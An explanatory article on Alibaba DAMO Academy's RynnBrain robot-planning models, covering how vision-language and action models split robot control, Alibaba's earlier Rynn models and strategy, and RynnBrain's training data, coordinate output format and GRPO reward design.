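# RynnBrain and Alibaba's robot AI models, from China's February 2026 releases to December 2026

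## What AI models for robots do

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots that the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba released in February 2026 through its research arm, DAMO Academy. The core models take in an instruction and camera images or video, and they output text and locations that specify what a robot should do next and where. Alibaba released them with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or adapt the models, whether or not the training data and code are also public.

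DAMO built RynnBrain on models from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the company's general-purpose AI. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, makes the Gemini models, including versions for robots. NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, also publishes robot models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a research group called Seed that works on video generation and robots.

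These models belong to a field called physical AI, which covers AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through machines such as robots and self-driving cars. The robot part is also called embodied AI. NVIDIA did much to popularize the broader term, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in January 2026 that "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI is here". According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang was launching driving models and new chips at the same event, so NVIDIA had a commercial interest in the claim. Researchers use the term too. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that physical action forms a loop, in which a robot's movement changes the scene its cameras record next. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, a robot's mistake, such as dropping a glass, can change the physical conditions for its next attempt.

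### From an instruction to a movement

*RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo et al., 2026), the technical report on the models, uses "Please help me tidy up the sink" as a sample instruction. No motor command corresponds to "tidy up". Many robot systems turn such an instruction into movement in three layers, with a planning model on top, an action model under it, and a controller at the bottom that drives the joints.

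The planner is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It works one step at a time, because every step changes the scene. In *HiVLA* (2026), a layered system, the planner receives the overall goal, the state of the gripper, the previous step, and images of the scene from before and after the last action. For the sink, it might output "pick up the left mug by the handle and put it on the rack." RynnBrain adds coordinates to such a step, giving a box around the mug, a point on the handle, and points that mark free space on the rack. Researchers call this grounding, which means linking words to places in an image. The handle is an affordance, a part of an object that a robot can act on.

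A vision-language-action model (VLA) then turns the planner's step into robot movements, using the current view from one or more cameras and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. In one common format, it outputs seven numbers for each moment of movement: three for the shift in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A VLA often predicts several moments at once, which is called an action chunk. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the model generates H actions from the history of observations and the task, and the robot carries out the first K of them (K ≤ H) before the model computes again from a fresh view. A large K saves computing, but the last movements are then based on an old image, so if the mug has rolled in the meantime, the hand still goes to where the mug was.

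These numbers are only targets. A controller converts them into motor commands and uses feedback from the body to correct errors, sometimes while the rest of the chunk is still running. (Dang and colleagues call the VLA itself a controller; the survey treats the two as separate.) The controller's job depends on the embodiment, the particular robot body with its own joints, hands and controls. In *RynnBrain 1.1*, for example, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked with a Unitree G1 humanoid, the two-armed Astribot-S1 and the Tianji-Wuji system with its many-fingered hand. A motion that suits one may be impossible for another. The step "Pick up the left mug by the handle" is the same for all three, so one planner can serve many bodies, while the layers below it need fitting to each.

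Speed is a practical reason for the split. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, on a single graphics card. It took about a tenth of a second to compute 2.7 seconds of movement. Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM from the Qwen team, took about a minute to compute 1.4 seconds of movement when it wrote out its reasoning first. A model that slow can't control a hand's movements, though it can still choose the robot's next step every so often.

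Suppose the wet mug slips out as the gripper closes. The cause could be an outdated estimate of the mug's position, a poor grasp, or a late movement. A closed gripper may be empty, but the next images show the mug still in the sink, so a good planner repeats or changes the step instead of moving on to the plate.

Not every system has all these parts. *DSWAM* (2026) has an optional planner, a RynnBrain-style VLM. When the planner is off, the user's words go straight to the action model. This is a world-action model, which combines choosing movements with the predictions of a world model. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, for example as video. It might predict that mugs will topple if the robot pulls out the plate beneath them.

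### What a general VLM lacks

Any good VLM can easily recognise mugs and racks, so it could in principle plan the sink task, but Dang and colleagues argue that general VLMs have a weak grasp of space, time and physics. For example, the robot may have passed the drying rack ten seconds ago and no longer have it in view, so the planner has to work out the rack's position from earlier video.

*GST-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at ByteDance Seed, tests models on this problem. Each model is given a video tour of a simulated indoor scene, then one new view from a spot off the route. It must answer questions such as the direction or distance to an object that the new view does not show. The best of 22 VLMs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 42.68, while people scored 79.08. When the researchers made the object visible in the new view, proprietary models gained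 up to 39 points, so their difficulty was mostly in combining many frames into one map. Open-weight models did not improve consistently. Further training on similar questions about other scenes raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, the Qwen model on which DAMO based the middle-sized RynnBrain, from 25.89 to 53.52.

*SpatialSkill* (2026) distinguishes models' spatial weakness from a lack of knowledge. On questions that require matching several views of a place, the best model in its comparison, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 58.14%, against 88.3% for people. On questions about taking another viewpoint, no model scored above 51.9%, while people scored 87.4%. The gap was only about five points on questions that depend on world knowledge. Four open models specialised for spatial tasks all scored below 50% overall.

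The strongest general models have closed part of this gap. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general model from the American company OpenAI, in September 2026. It scored 89.6 on reasoning about three dimensions and multiple views, close to the human score of 94.1. On embodied understanding, it beat Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a Google model made for robots, by 82.3 to 78.5. It did worse on tasks that need exact answers. When it reconstructed 3D shape from several images, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialised model. In October, *Perception Test 2026* (2026) still concluded that frontier models fall short of average humans in perception, especially in spatial understanding.

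GPT-6 Astra can even output robot actions itself, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five reports by teams that tried this. The main obstacle is time. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a trial in which 30 seconds of locomotion took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulated physics paused during each call. The model also had trouble coordinating the contacts of a robot hand's fingers. For the largest models, then, the case against using a general VLM now rests more on precision and speed than on understanding. Small open models, the kind that could run on a robot, are still weak at understanding.

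A VLM's plan is also normally text alone, which causes another problem. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives the example of a planner that splits "make me a sandwich" into steps such as "open the bread bag". Such steps are flexible but can be ambiguous. The alternatives the review lists are program code, which is precise but brittle, and pictures of the goal, which take a lot of computation to generate. At the sink, "pick up the mug" leaves the VLA to choose between two identical mugs. Dang and colleagues had Gemini write plans as text and π0.5 carry them out. The robot often grasped or placed the wrong thing when objects were identical or positions had to be exact. They credit the coordinates in RynnBrain's plans with avoiding this. But their own system used a different planner and a different VLA, so the trial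 cannot show how much the coordinates contributed.

### What robot training overwrites

The alternative is to train a VLM on movements from the start. Developers make most VLAs this way, by continuing a VLM's training on recordings of robots at work until it predicts the recorded movements. The model often loses some of the VLM's knowledge as it gains this skill. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, with π0.5, which the paper treats as PaliGemma's descendant. On three sets of simulated manipulation tasks, PaliGemma's success rate was zero and π0.5's was between 88% and 96%. On a standard test of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8 and π0.5 scored 8.2.

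*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall in Qwen3-VL-4B. After training on robot data alone, the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object appears in an image, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score around 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers and was not simply misjudging the images.

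Training a vision-language model on robot movements can erode its general ability, because the training changes the same parameters that carry that ability and nothing in it penalises the loss. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to the mismatch between the internet-scale data the model first learned from and the robot recordings it is trained on afterwards.

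This may not matter for a robot that only ever moves the same mug, but it seems to matter when the task is unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues tested models on 50 simulated tasks from a benchmark the models had not been trained on. Three of the four VLAs succeeded in 1.4% to 2.4% of attempts and the fourth in 10.8%. Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM with no added robot training, reached 8.2% when it reasoned first. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) similarly reports that VLAs whose training continued to include images and text did better on average in tasks that depend on world knowledge, though not in every category.

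Researchers are less sure how to prevent the loss. Yu and colleagues mixed general data with robot data in equal parts, but the decline still occurred. Guo's team had more success with Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on over 5,000 hours of robot data, with general data making up 37% of the training tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and its scores on four general and spatial tests fell by between 0.6 and 6.3 points. Their model also writes its actions as text, such as "move x +5.0", and a special prompt marks robot tasks. The experiment did not test these methods separately, so it is unclear which of them protected the model. Aissi and colleagues instead repaired the damage after training, by blending the parameters of π0.5 with those of the original VLM. The blended model scored 48.7 on the photograph questions and kept success rates of 88% to 93% on the manipulation tasks.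 One network can evidently have both robot skill and general knowledge, although the usual training does not produce that result.

An embodied foundation model is meant to avoid both failings. Its developers start from a VLM and train it further to locate objects in egocentric video (filmed from the viewpoint of the person or robot acting), answer spatial questions and plan the next step. They keep general images and text in the training data, and the model still outputs words and coordinates. The finished model can plan for many robots. Developers can also turn it into a VLA through post-training, which is further training that adapts a trained model to a narrower task.

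The first RynnBrain models came in three sizes, 2B, 8B and 30B-A3B, where B stands for billions of parameters. The 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that only part of the network runs for each token. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, so it needs roughly the computation of a 3B model but the memory for all 30 billion. DAMO chose the 2B model as the base of its own VLA so that the robot could react quickly.

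## Alibaba's robotics work before February 2026

Alibaba's interest in robots grew out of its cloud business. On 24 February 2025, the company committed to spending at least RMB 380 billion ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on both in the previous decade (Alibaba, 2025). Chief executive Eddie Wu called cloud computing Alibaba's clearest source of revenue from AI and said its main long-term goal was artificial general intelligence. He also spoke of AI that could replicate physical as well as intellectual labour.

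On 24 September 2025, at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference, Wu explained how free models fit into this plan. He wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns from the services that run on it. Alibaba likewise gives away model weights and sells computing. Developers can run a free Qwen model on any machine, including a rival's cloud, so Alibaba earns nothing from the download. It earns when they rent its servers to adapt or run the model, or upgrade to a model that Alibaba does not give away. One such model was Qwen3-Max, the conference's trillion-parameter flagship. Alibaba sold access to it through its cloud and did not publish the weights, although Geopolitechs calls it open-source.

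Developers took up the free models. At the time of the conference, Alibaba (2025) counted over 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and its Wan image and video generators, and about 170,000 models that others had derived from them. By 21 January 2026, Qwen alone had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one team's automated systems can download the same model many times.

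Cloud revenue is better evidence that the plan was working. Excluding sales to Alibaba's own subsidiaries, it grew 11% year on year in the last quarter of 2024, 29% in the third quarter of 2025 and 35% in the fourth. Alibaba does not report how much of this growth came from customers who started with a free Qwen model. The growth was also expensive. Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results* reports capital spending on AI and cloud of about RMB 120 billion over four quarters, while the cloud division's adjusted operating profit in the last of those quarters was RMB 3.6 billion.

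Robots were a small part of Wu's speech. He predicted that agents and robots might one day outnumber people. He also argued that AI still learns about the physical world from what people have written, and that it would need raw data from the world itself to surpass them. His example was a car designer's AI that learns from all the data a vehicle produces rather than from customer surveys. A robot's cameras and joints would also provide such data, and robot developers would be another group of cloud customers.

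### The first Rynn models

By then DAMO had already released robot models of its own. In August 2025 it published RynnEC, a VLM for understanding indoor scenes; RynnVLA-001, a VLA; and RynnRCP (Robotics Context Protocol), software that links models to robots. RynnRCP passes sensor readings to a model and the model's actions back to the robot, so developers don't have to rewrite that link for every pairing of model and robot. Largely the same people made RynnBrain, whose authors include eight of RynnEC's nine and nine of RynnVLA-001's thirteen.

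Words alone do not settle which of two identical mugs a user means. *RynnEC* (Dang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the user mark an object with a mask, which picks out exactly the pixels that belong to it. The model builds on an existing VLM, VideoLLaMA3, which contains a Qwen2.5 language model, and adds two modules. A region encoder pools the visual features under the mask into a form that the language model can process alongside the question. When the answer is an object, the language model outputs a special marker, and a mask decoder adapted from Meta's segmentation model SAM 2 outlines the object in the video.

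Training such a model takes video shot inside homes and labeled in detail, and little of it existed. The team collected 20,832 egocentric videos in more than 200 houses, varying the route, the lighting and the height of the camera. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Qwen VLM, listed the objects in each video. The detector Grounding DINO 1.5 located them once per second of video, and SAM 2 tracked them in between, producing 1.14 million masks.

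The researchers used the masks to make two kinds of question. Qwen2.5-VL wrote questions and answers about the objects' properties, such as colour, material or function, and people filtered them. For spatial questions, software reconstructed each scene in 3D from the ordinary video and located the floor, so that heights had a common baseline. A program could then measure, for example, the distance between a teddy bear and a pillow and put the number into a question template. The method needs no depth sensor, so it is cheap to extend to new homes, but any errors in the reconstruction carry over into the training answers.

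The finished model came in 2B and 7B versions. On RynnEC-Bench, a test that the team built from ten other houses, they scored 54.4 and 56.2, against 45.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours RynnEC, because its training questions and the test questions came from the same process. Gemini also could not take masks as input, so the researchers drew coloured boxes on its videos. Gemini was still slightly better on object properties (64.0 to the 7B model's 61.4), and RynnEC's lead came from spatial questions, where it scored 54.5 to Gemini's 37.8. On VSI-Bench, an outside test of spatial understanding from video, RynnEC-7B scored 45.8 and OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o scored 43.6. RynnEC also planned routes better than its base model, although it had not trained on that task.

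RynnBrain kept most of this but dropped the two added modules. In the RynnBrain report, Dang and colleagues describe the same sequence of Qwen2.5-VL, Grounding DINO 1.5 and SAM 2 for labelling objects, and the same 3D reconstruction for spatial questions. Instead of using masks, RynnBrain reads and writes positions as coordinates in the text, along with the video frame number. A box is less precise than a mask because it includes some background, but a language model can read and write it without extra modules.

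RynnBrain's own benchmark also reuses two of RynnEC's scoring rules. Mean relative accuracy, used for sizes and distances, is the share of ten limits, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer's error is below. If two objects are 3 metres apart and the model answers 3.5, the error is 16.7%, which is below seven of the limits, so the score is 0.7. Rotational accuracy, used for directions, is 1 − min(d/90, 1), where d is the error in degrees. An answer that is 30 degrees off scores 0.67, and one that is at least 90 degrees off scores zero.

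### Learning movement from human video

RynnVLA-001 addressed another shortage, that of robot recordings. Someone has to steer a robot by hand to make them, which is slow, whereas the web is full of videos of people using their hands. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RynnVLA-001*, gathered 12 million egocentric clips of this kind. Their filter rejected any video that showed a face, a sign that someone else was holding the camera, and kept frames in which hands were visible. Training then had three stages:

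1. The model learned to predict the next frames of a video from one image and a short description. It started from Chameleon, a Meta model that generates images, and also saw 244,000 robot videos.
2. It learned to predict the path of the person's wrists along with the frames, using recordings from Apple Vision Pro headsets. A wrist moves roughly as a robot's gripper does, so this stage connects pictures to movement.
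3. It learned to control a real robot arm, the small SO100, from 798 demonstrations of three tasks: moving green blocks, moving strawberries and putting a pen in a holder.

RynnVLA-001 predicts one compact code for each action chunk instead of outputting each movement directly. A separate network, ActionVAE, learns to compress action chunks into these codes and to expand the codes into smooth series of movements. In a simulated test in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, the model completed an average of 4.16 tasks with these codes and 4.02 with raw movements. When it controls the arm, RynnVLA-001 skips predicting future frames to save time.

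Jiang and colleagues compared RynnVLA-001 with two open models, π0 from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, after training all three further on the same demonstrations. RynnVLA-001 succeeded in 90.6% of trials, π0 in 70.4% and GR00T in 55.6%. The scoring was lenient, since the arm had to place only one of the target objects and could miss up to five grasps in a row. On the first attempt, RynnVLA-001 succeeded 56.7% of the time and π0 56.3%, so its lead seems to come mostly from retries.

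The comparison between versions of the model is more convincing. The success rate was 50.0% when the model started from Chameleon's original weights and trained only on the robot demonstrations. Training on human video beforehand raised it to 84.4%, and adding the wrist stage raised it to 90.6%. But the skill was still brittle. When the researchers raised the front camera, the arm could no longer put the pen in its holder. A version trained only with no other objects on the table failed in all ten attempts to pick a strawberry from among pens and blocks, while the full model succeeded nine times.

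RynnBrain took less from this project than from RynnEC. Like this project, it learns from egocentric video before any robot-specific training, and its VLA model predicts action chunks. However, it does not generate video or use ActionVAE, and its VLA model was built on RynnBrain-2B, which had been trained to locate things rather than predict frames.

### Qwen3-VL, the base of RynnBrain

DAMO also changed the underlying VLM to Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba introduced in September 2025 and recommended for robotics and navigation. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes six sizes. Four (2B, 4B, 8B and 32B) are dense, meaning the whole network runs for every token. The other two (30B-A3B and 235B-A22B) are mixtures of experts. DAMO built each of RynnBrain's three sizes on the Qwen3-VL model of the same size.

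All six have three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into a grid of features. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. A Qwen3 language model then processes the visual tokens together with the text and generates the answer. An encoder's last layer tends to capture what an object is better than its fine detail, so Qwen3-VL also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. This adds detail without making the input longer.

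To understand video, the model also needs to know when each frame occurs. The previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, encoded time in the numbers that mark each token's position. In long videos these numbers became very large and widely spaced, which made it hard for the model to keep track of time. Qwen3-VL writes the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. This uses a few more tokens, but the model can read the time like any other text. Qwen3-VL also encodes position differently. Each token's position has a time, a height and a width, which the model represents with signals that vary at different rates. Earlier versions gave each of the three its own band of rates, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL uses both fast and slow rates for all three. It can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and its training included videos of up to two hours. This capacity could help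 with the drying rack that has gone out of view, although the model may not use a long input well.

Qwen3-VL was also trained in some skills that robots need. Its training data labelled objects as "graspable" or "pressable" and included questions such as "What should I move first to reach the book behind the monitor?" It gives positions in an image on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which RynnBrain also uses. The centre is always (500, 500), whatever the size of the image.

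The largest Qwen3-VL did well on such tasks. It scored 69.9 on RefSpatial-Bench, which asks a model to point to a place described in a sentence, compared with 36.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ERQA, a set of questions about robot scenes, it scored 52.5, behind Gemini at 55.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 65.7. The smaller versions that DAMO could hope to run on a robot were weaker. In Dang and colleagues' tests for RynnBrain, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.4 on RefSpatial-Bench and 44.8 on ERQA. DAMO therefore began with a model that already had some spatial skill, so any gain from RynnBrain's training has to be measured against that model.

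### Partners, investments and a second robot team

At the September conference, Alibaba also agreed to offer NVIDIA's physical-AI software on PAI, its cloud platform for AI developers. Geopolitechs names three of the products: Isaac Sim, which simulates robots and their surroundings; Isaac Lab, which trains robots inside such simulations; and Cosmos, a family of world models. A robotics company could use NVIDIA's tools on Alibaba's servers to prepare data, train a model and test it in simulation. Alibaba earns money from the computing whichever company's model the customer trains, so the deal fits Wu's strategy, even though DAMO would soon be comparing RynnBrain with a Cosmos model.

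Alibaba also invested in robot makers. In 2025 it joined a funding round for Unitree, whose G1 humanoid DAMO later used in its work on RynnBrain 1.1. That September, Alibaba's cloud division led a round for X Square Robot, a Shenzhen start-up that develops robots and the models that control them. These investments give Alibaba a share in companies that need a lot of computing, but do not require those companies to use Qwen or RynnBrain.

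In October 2025 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, announced on X that he had set up a small team for robotics and embodied AI. He argued that models that could already use tools and memory should move from the virtual world into the physical one. Alibaba now had two groups working on robot models, DAMO's and Qwen's. The Qwen group released its own robot models in June 2026, four months after RynnBrain.

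### The Chinese field in January 2026

Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) includes an AI-generated digest that lists several other Chinese companies already working on AI for robots. In July 2025 Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, and a partner laboratory launched Tairos, an open platform that robot makers can build on. Dobot, a maker of robotic arms, used it to run arms on factory lines without constant reprogramming. On 5 January 2026 the start-up Galaxea AI introduced G0 Plus, a model that lets robots follow spoken or written commands without special training for each task. Five days later Spirit AI released Spirit-v1.5 as open source. Its developers had focused on collecting data in many different environments so that the model would cope better with new ones.

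On 12 January X Square announced a further RMB 1 billion ($144 million) from investors that included ByteDance, so two of China's largest AI developers now had stakes in the company. Two days later the American start-up Skild AI, which makes general-purpose control models for many kinds of robot, announced $1.4 billion, almost ten times as much, from backers including SoftBank and NVIDIA.

RynnBrain was therefore not China's first open robot model, or even Alibaba's. Spirit AI had published its model a month before RynnBrain's launch, and π0 and GR00T N1.5, the two models that DAMO used for comparison in 2025, both came from American companies. A Bloomberg report on the launch, published in The Star as *Alibaba pushes into robotics AI with open-source ‘RynnBrain’*, understates what companies had done when it says that open-source releases in physical AI had until then come mainly from universities.

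The Chinese government encouraged this work. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on humanoid robots, with goals of a basic innovation system and mass production by 2025, and a secure supply chain and internationally competitive companies by 2027. The ministry divided the technology into a "brain" of large AI models that perceive and decide, a "cerebellum" that controls movement, and the limbs. In March 2025 the government's annual work report named embodied AI among the industries of the future that China should foster, and in October the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan did the same. RynnBrain matches the guidelines' description of a "brain", but DAMO may not have built it in response to them, since Alibaba had its own commercial reasons.

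## How RynnBrain was built

DAMO announced RynnBrain and released seven models on Tuesday, 10 February 2026. Three are foundation models of different sizes. DAMO made each of the other four by training a foundation model further for one kind of task.

| Model | Built from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B | General use in robots |
| RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | General use in robots |
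| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | General use in robots |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Step-by-step reasoning about places |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Following directions through a building |
| RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-8B | Planning what a robot's arms do next |
| RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Planning what a robot's arms do next |

All seven models had downloadable weights at launch. The Hugging Face page by Dang and colleagues dates the weights to 2 February, eight days before the announcement. On 18 February, the page linked to all seven models on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Alibaba's English announcement, by Liu, lists the same three sizes and three specialised types.

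The technical report followed on 17 February and describes one more model, RynnBrain-VLA, which controls a robot arm. According to the report, all the model checkpoints are public. However, RynnBrain-VLA was missing from both the Hugging Face list and Dang and colleagues' launch-day project page. A robotics company could download DAMO's planner but had to find or train its own action model.

DAMO released the family under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models if they keep the licence and copyright notices. It also published its code and a new benchmark. The report does not list the training data as public, although much of it comes from datasets that others had already published. On 27 February Dang and colleagues still listed the original seven models. By late May Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain 8B* page also listed a 4B version.

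### Locations as whole numbers

RynnBrain uses Qwen3-VL's architecture unchanged. DAMO started with Qwen3-VL's weights and trained them further, so anything RynnBrain can do that Qwen3-VL cannot comes from the new training data and the format of the answers.

The model treats every visual input as a sequence of frames. A photograph is a sequence with one frame. For a video, the software picks frames at even intervals. The frames are numbered, so a question or answer can refer to a particular moment, such as frame 12.

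Within a frame, the model gives every location on Qwen3-VL's scale, as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Suppose the robot's camera takes images 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the handle of the left mug is 832 pixels from the left edge and 414 from the top. The conversion is:

- x = 1,000 × 832 / 1,280 = 650
- y = 1,000 × 414 / 720 = 575

If the handle is clearest in frame 12, the model's answer is `affordance, frame 12: (650, 575)`. The real output puts the frame number and the point between a pair of tags with the word "affordance", so that other software can find them. That software then converts the point back to pixels. One step on the scale is 1.28 pixels wide in this image, so rounding moves the point by less than a pixel.

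The other kinds of location differ only in the tag and in how many points the model writes.

| Location | What the model writes | Example for the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two opposite corners of a box | (540, 470), (665, 690) |
| Affordance | One point | (650, 575) |
| Area | Several points inside it | (210, 330), (260, 335), (240, 370) |
| Path | Up to ten points in order | (650, 575), (520, 400), (240, 350) |
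| Grasp | Four corners of a rectangle that gives the gripper's position, angle and width | (630, 550), (670, 550), (670, 600), (630, 600) |

Dang and colleagues call these numbers "discrete coordinate tokens". The model does not measure a position with a special part of the network. It chooses each number from a limited set, just as it chooses the next word. A plan can therefore mix words and places freely, and a single loss covers both:

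L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V)

Here V is the visual input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer, whether words or coordinates. For each token, the model takes the frames and the correct tokens so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

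This loss has a weakness when it is used for locations, because it depends only on the probability of the exact correct answer and ignores how far off the wrong answers are. If the correct x is 650, two models that give 650 the same probability get the same loss even if one puts the rest of its probability on 651 and the other puts it on 100, although the first error would hardly affect a robot and the second would make it miss the mug. The reinforcement learning that DAMO later used for the CoP model takes distance into account.

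DAMO also changed how it averages the loss. The usual method averages over all tokens in a batch, so a 500-token description of a video counts fifty times as much as a 10-token answer with coordinates. DAMO first averages within each sample and then across samples, which gives the two equal weight. DAMO said it did this for speed, because the GPUs no longer have to exchange token counts. The change also makes each token of a short answer count for more, and most answers about locations are short.

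Training also slowed down when one GPU had several long samples, because all the others had to wait for it. DAMO's software sorts the samples in a batch by length and always gives the next one to the GPU with the least work so far. Dang and colleagues report that the whole approach doubled training efficiency.

### Twenty million training samples

The training set has 19.89 million samples, which fall into four categories.

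| Category | Samples (millions) | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4.80 | 24.1% | Ordinary questions and descriptions for images and video |
| Cognition | 7.67 | 38.6% | First-person activities (2.77), space (2.50), objects (1.10), reading text (1.00), counting (0.30) |
| Localisation | 7.26 | 36.5% | Areas (3.37), objects (1.20), affordances (1.13), grasps (1.00), paths (0.56) |
| Planning | 0.16 | 0.8% | Next steps in manipulation tasks, with locations |

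DAMO included the general data to preserve Qwen3-VL's existing capabilities. It also used a low learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁶ for the two larger models), so each update changed the original weights only slightly.

These counts are approximate. The affordance sources the report describes add up to about 0.74 million samples, not 1.13 million, and the text gives 1.3 million for grasps where the table gives 1.00 million.

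Labelling millions of samples by hand would have cost too much, so DAMO let other models do most of the labelling and used people where a mistake would matter most. For example, to build the data for reading text, which a robot needs for labels and packaging, the team started with existing collections of first-person video. A text detector found the writing in them, and software cut the videos into 85,324 clips of 3 to 15 seconds. For each clip, people then typed out the text, outlined it, and marked the frame where it first appears and the one where it is clearest.

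These labels made it easy to produce questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 256,000 questions that a person in the scene might ask, such as which brand of sponge to use for cleaning up. The team filtered out those that a model could answer without the video. The team also used templates to produce another 722,000 simpler questions.

For areas, affordances and paths in video, a language model wrote the instruction and people marked the correct points. This is slow, and DAMO made only about 6,000 video samples of each kind. The rest of the path data, more than half a million samples, comes almost entirely from still images, as does the affordance data. The area data includes more video because the team added 222,000 video samples from Molmo2, an existing dataset. For objects, DAMO made 300,000 samples from egocentric footage with the automatic labelling it had developed for RynnEC, and people filtered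 all of them.

The planning data is the smallest category, even though planning is the model's main job in a robot. Each sample contains the frames up to the current moment, an overall instruction and the next step. An in-house model divided long recordings of robot tasks into steps, and people checked the result. The team then added boxes and points to randomly chosen frames.

### Reasoning with marked places

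RynnBrain-CoP reasons before it answers. CoP stands for "chain of point". Whenever the reasoning mentions a thing or a place, the model also marks its location with a box or point in a numbered video frame. This ties each step to something in the video. Dang and colleagues argue that purely verbal reasoning drifts away from the scene, so a model may reason about a cup that is not there.

To create training examples of this reasoning, DAMO had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, write out the steps for an instruction and put brackets around every object or place it mentioned. An in-house model sorted the bracketed items into objects and areas. People then reviewed the text, chose the clearest frame for each item, and drew a box around each object or placed points on each area. DAMO then trained RynnBrain-8B on the results for one pass.

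In one of the report's examples, the finished model is instructed to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. Its output marks the sofa with four points in frame 7, mentions two patterned pillows and selects the one on the far left. It also includes the reasoning that soft objects are best lifted by grasping the main body, and gives the point (347, 369) as the answer.

The marks are a weaker safeguard than they seem, though. The model gives the two pillows a single box, (213, 185) to (480, 489), and then uses the same box for the pillow on the far left. The coordinates therefore don't show any comparison between the pillows, which was the hard part of the instruction. In a second example, the model has to move some black chopsticks. Its box around them ends at x = 206, but its path starts at x = 258, outside the box. These are only two examples, but DAMO chose them for the report,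 and in both the marks match the reasoning only loosely.

### Rewards for being close

After this stage, DAMO trained the CoP model with reinforcement learning. A formula scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DAMO used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method in its DeepSeekMath work.

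A score means little by itself. A reward of 0.5 is good for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the training needs an estimate of what to expect. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to supply that estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this network is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the average of those attempts becomes the standard. DAMO used five attempts per question. The advantage of attempt i, which is how much better or worse it did than the group, is

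Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / (std(r₁, …, r₅) + ε)

where r is the reward, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

DAMO wrote three reward formulas, one for each type of answer. The simplest, the area reward, is the share of the model's points that fall inside a polygon people have drawn around the correct area. Suppose the free space on the drying rack is a rectangle from (600, 200) to (800, 300) and the model answers with (620, 220), (700, 250), (780, 290) and (830, 260). The first three points are inside, but the last is outside because its x-coordinate is greater than 800, so the reward is 3/4 = 0.75.

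Suppose the model's five attempts at this question have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their four points inside the rectangle. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354. The advantages are 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. The third, whose reward equals the mean, has no direct effect. The second is the attempt worked out above.

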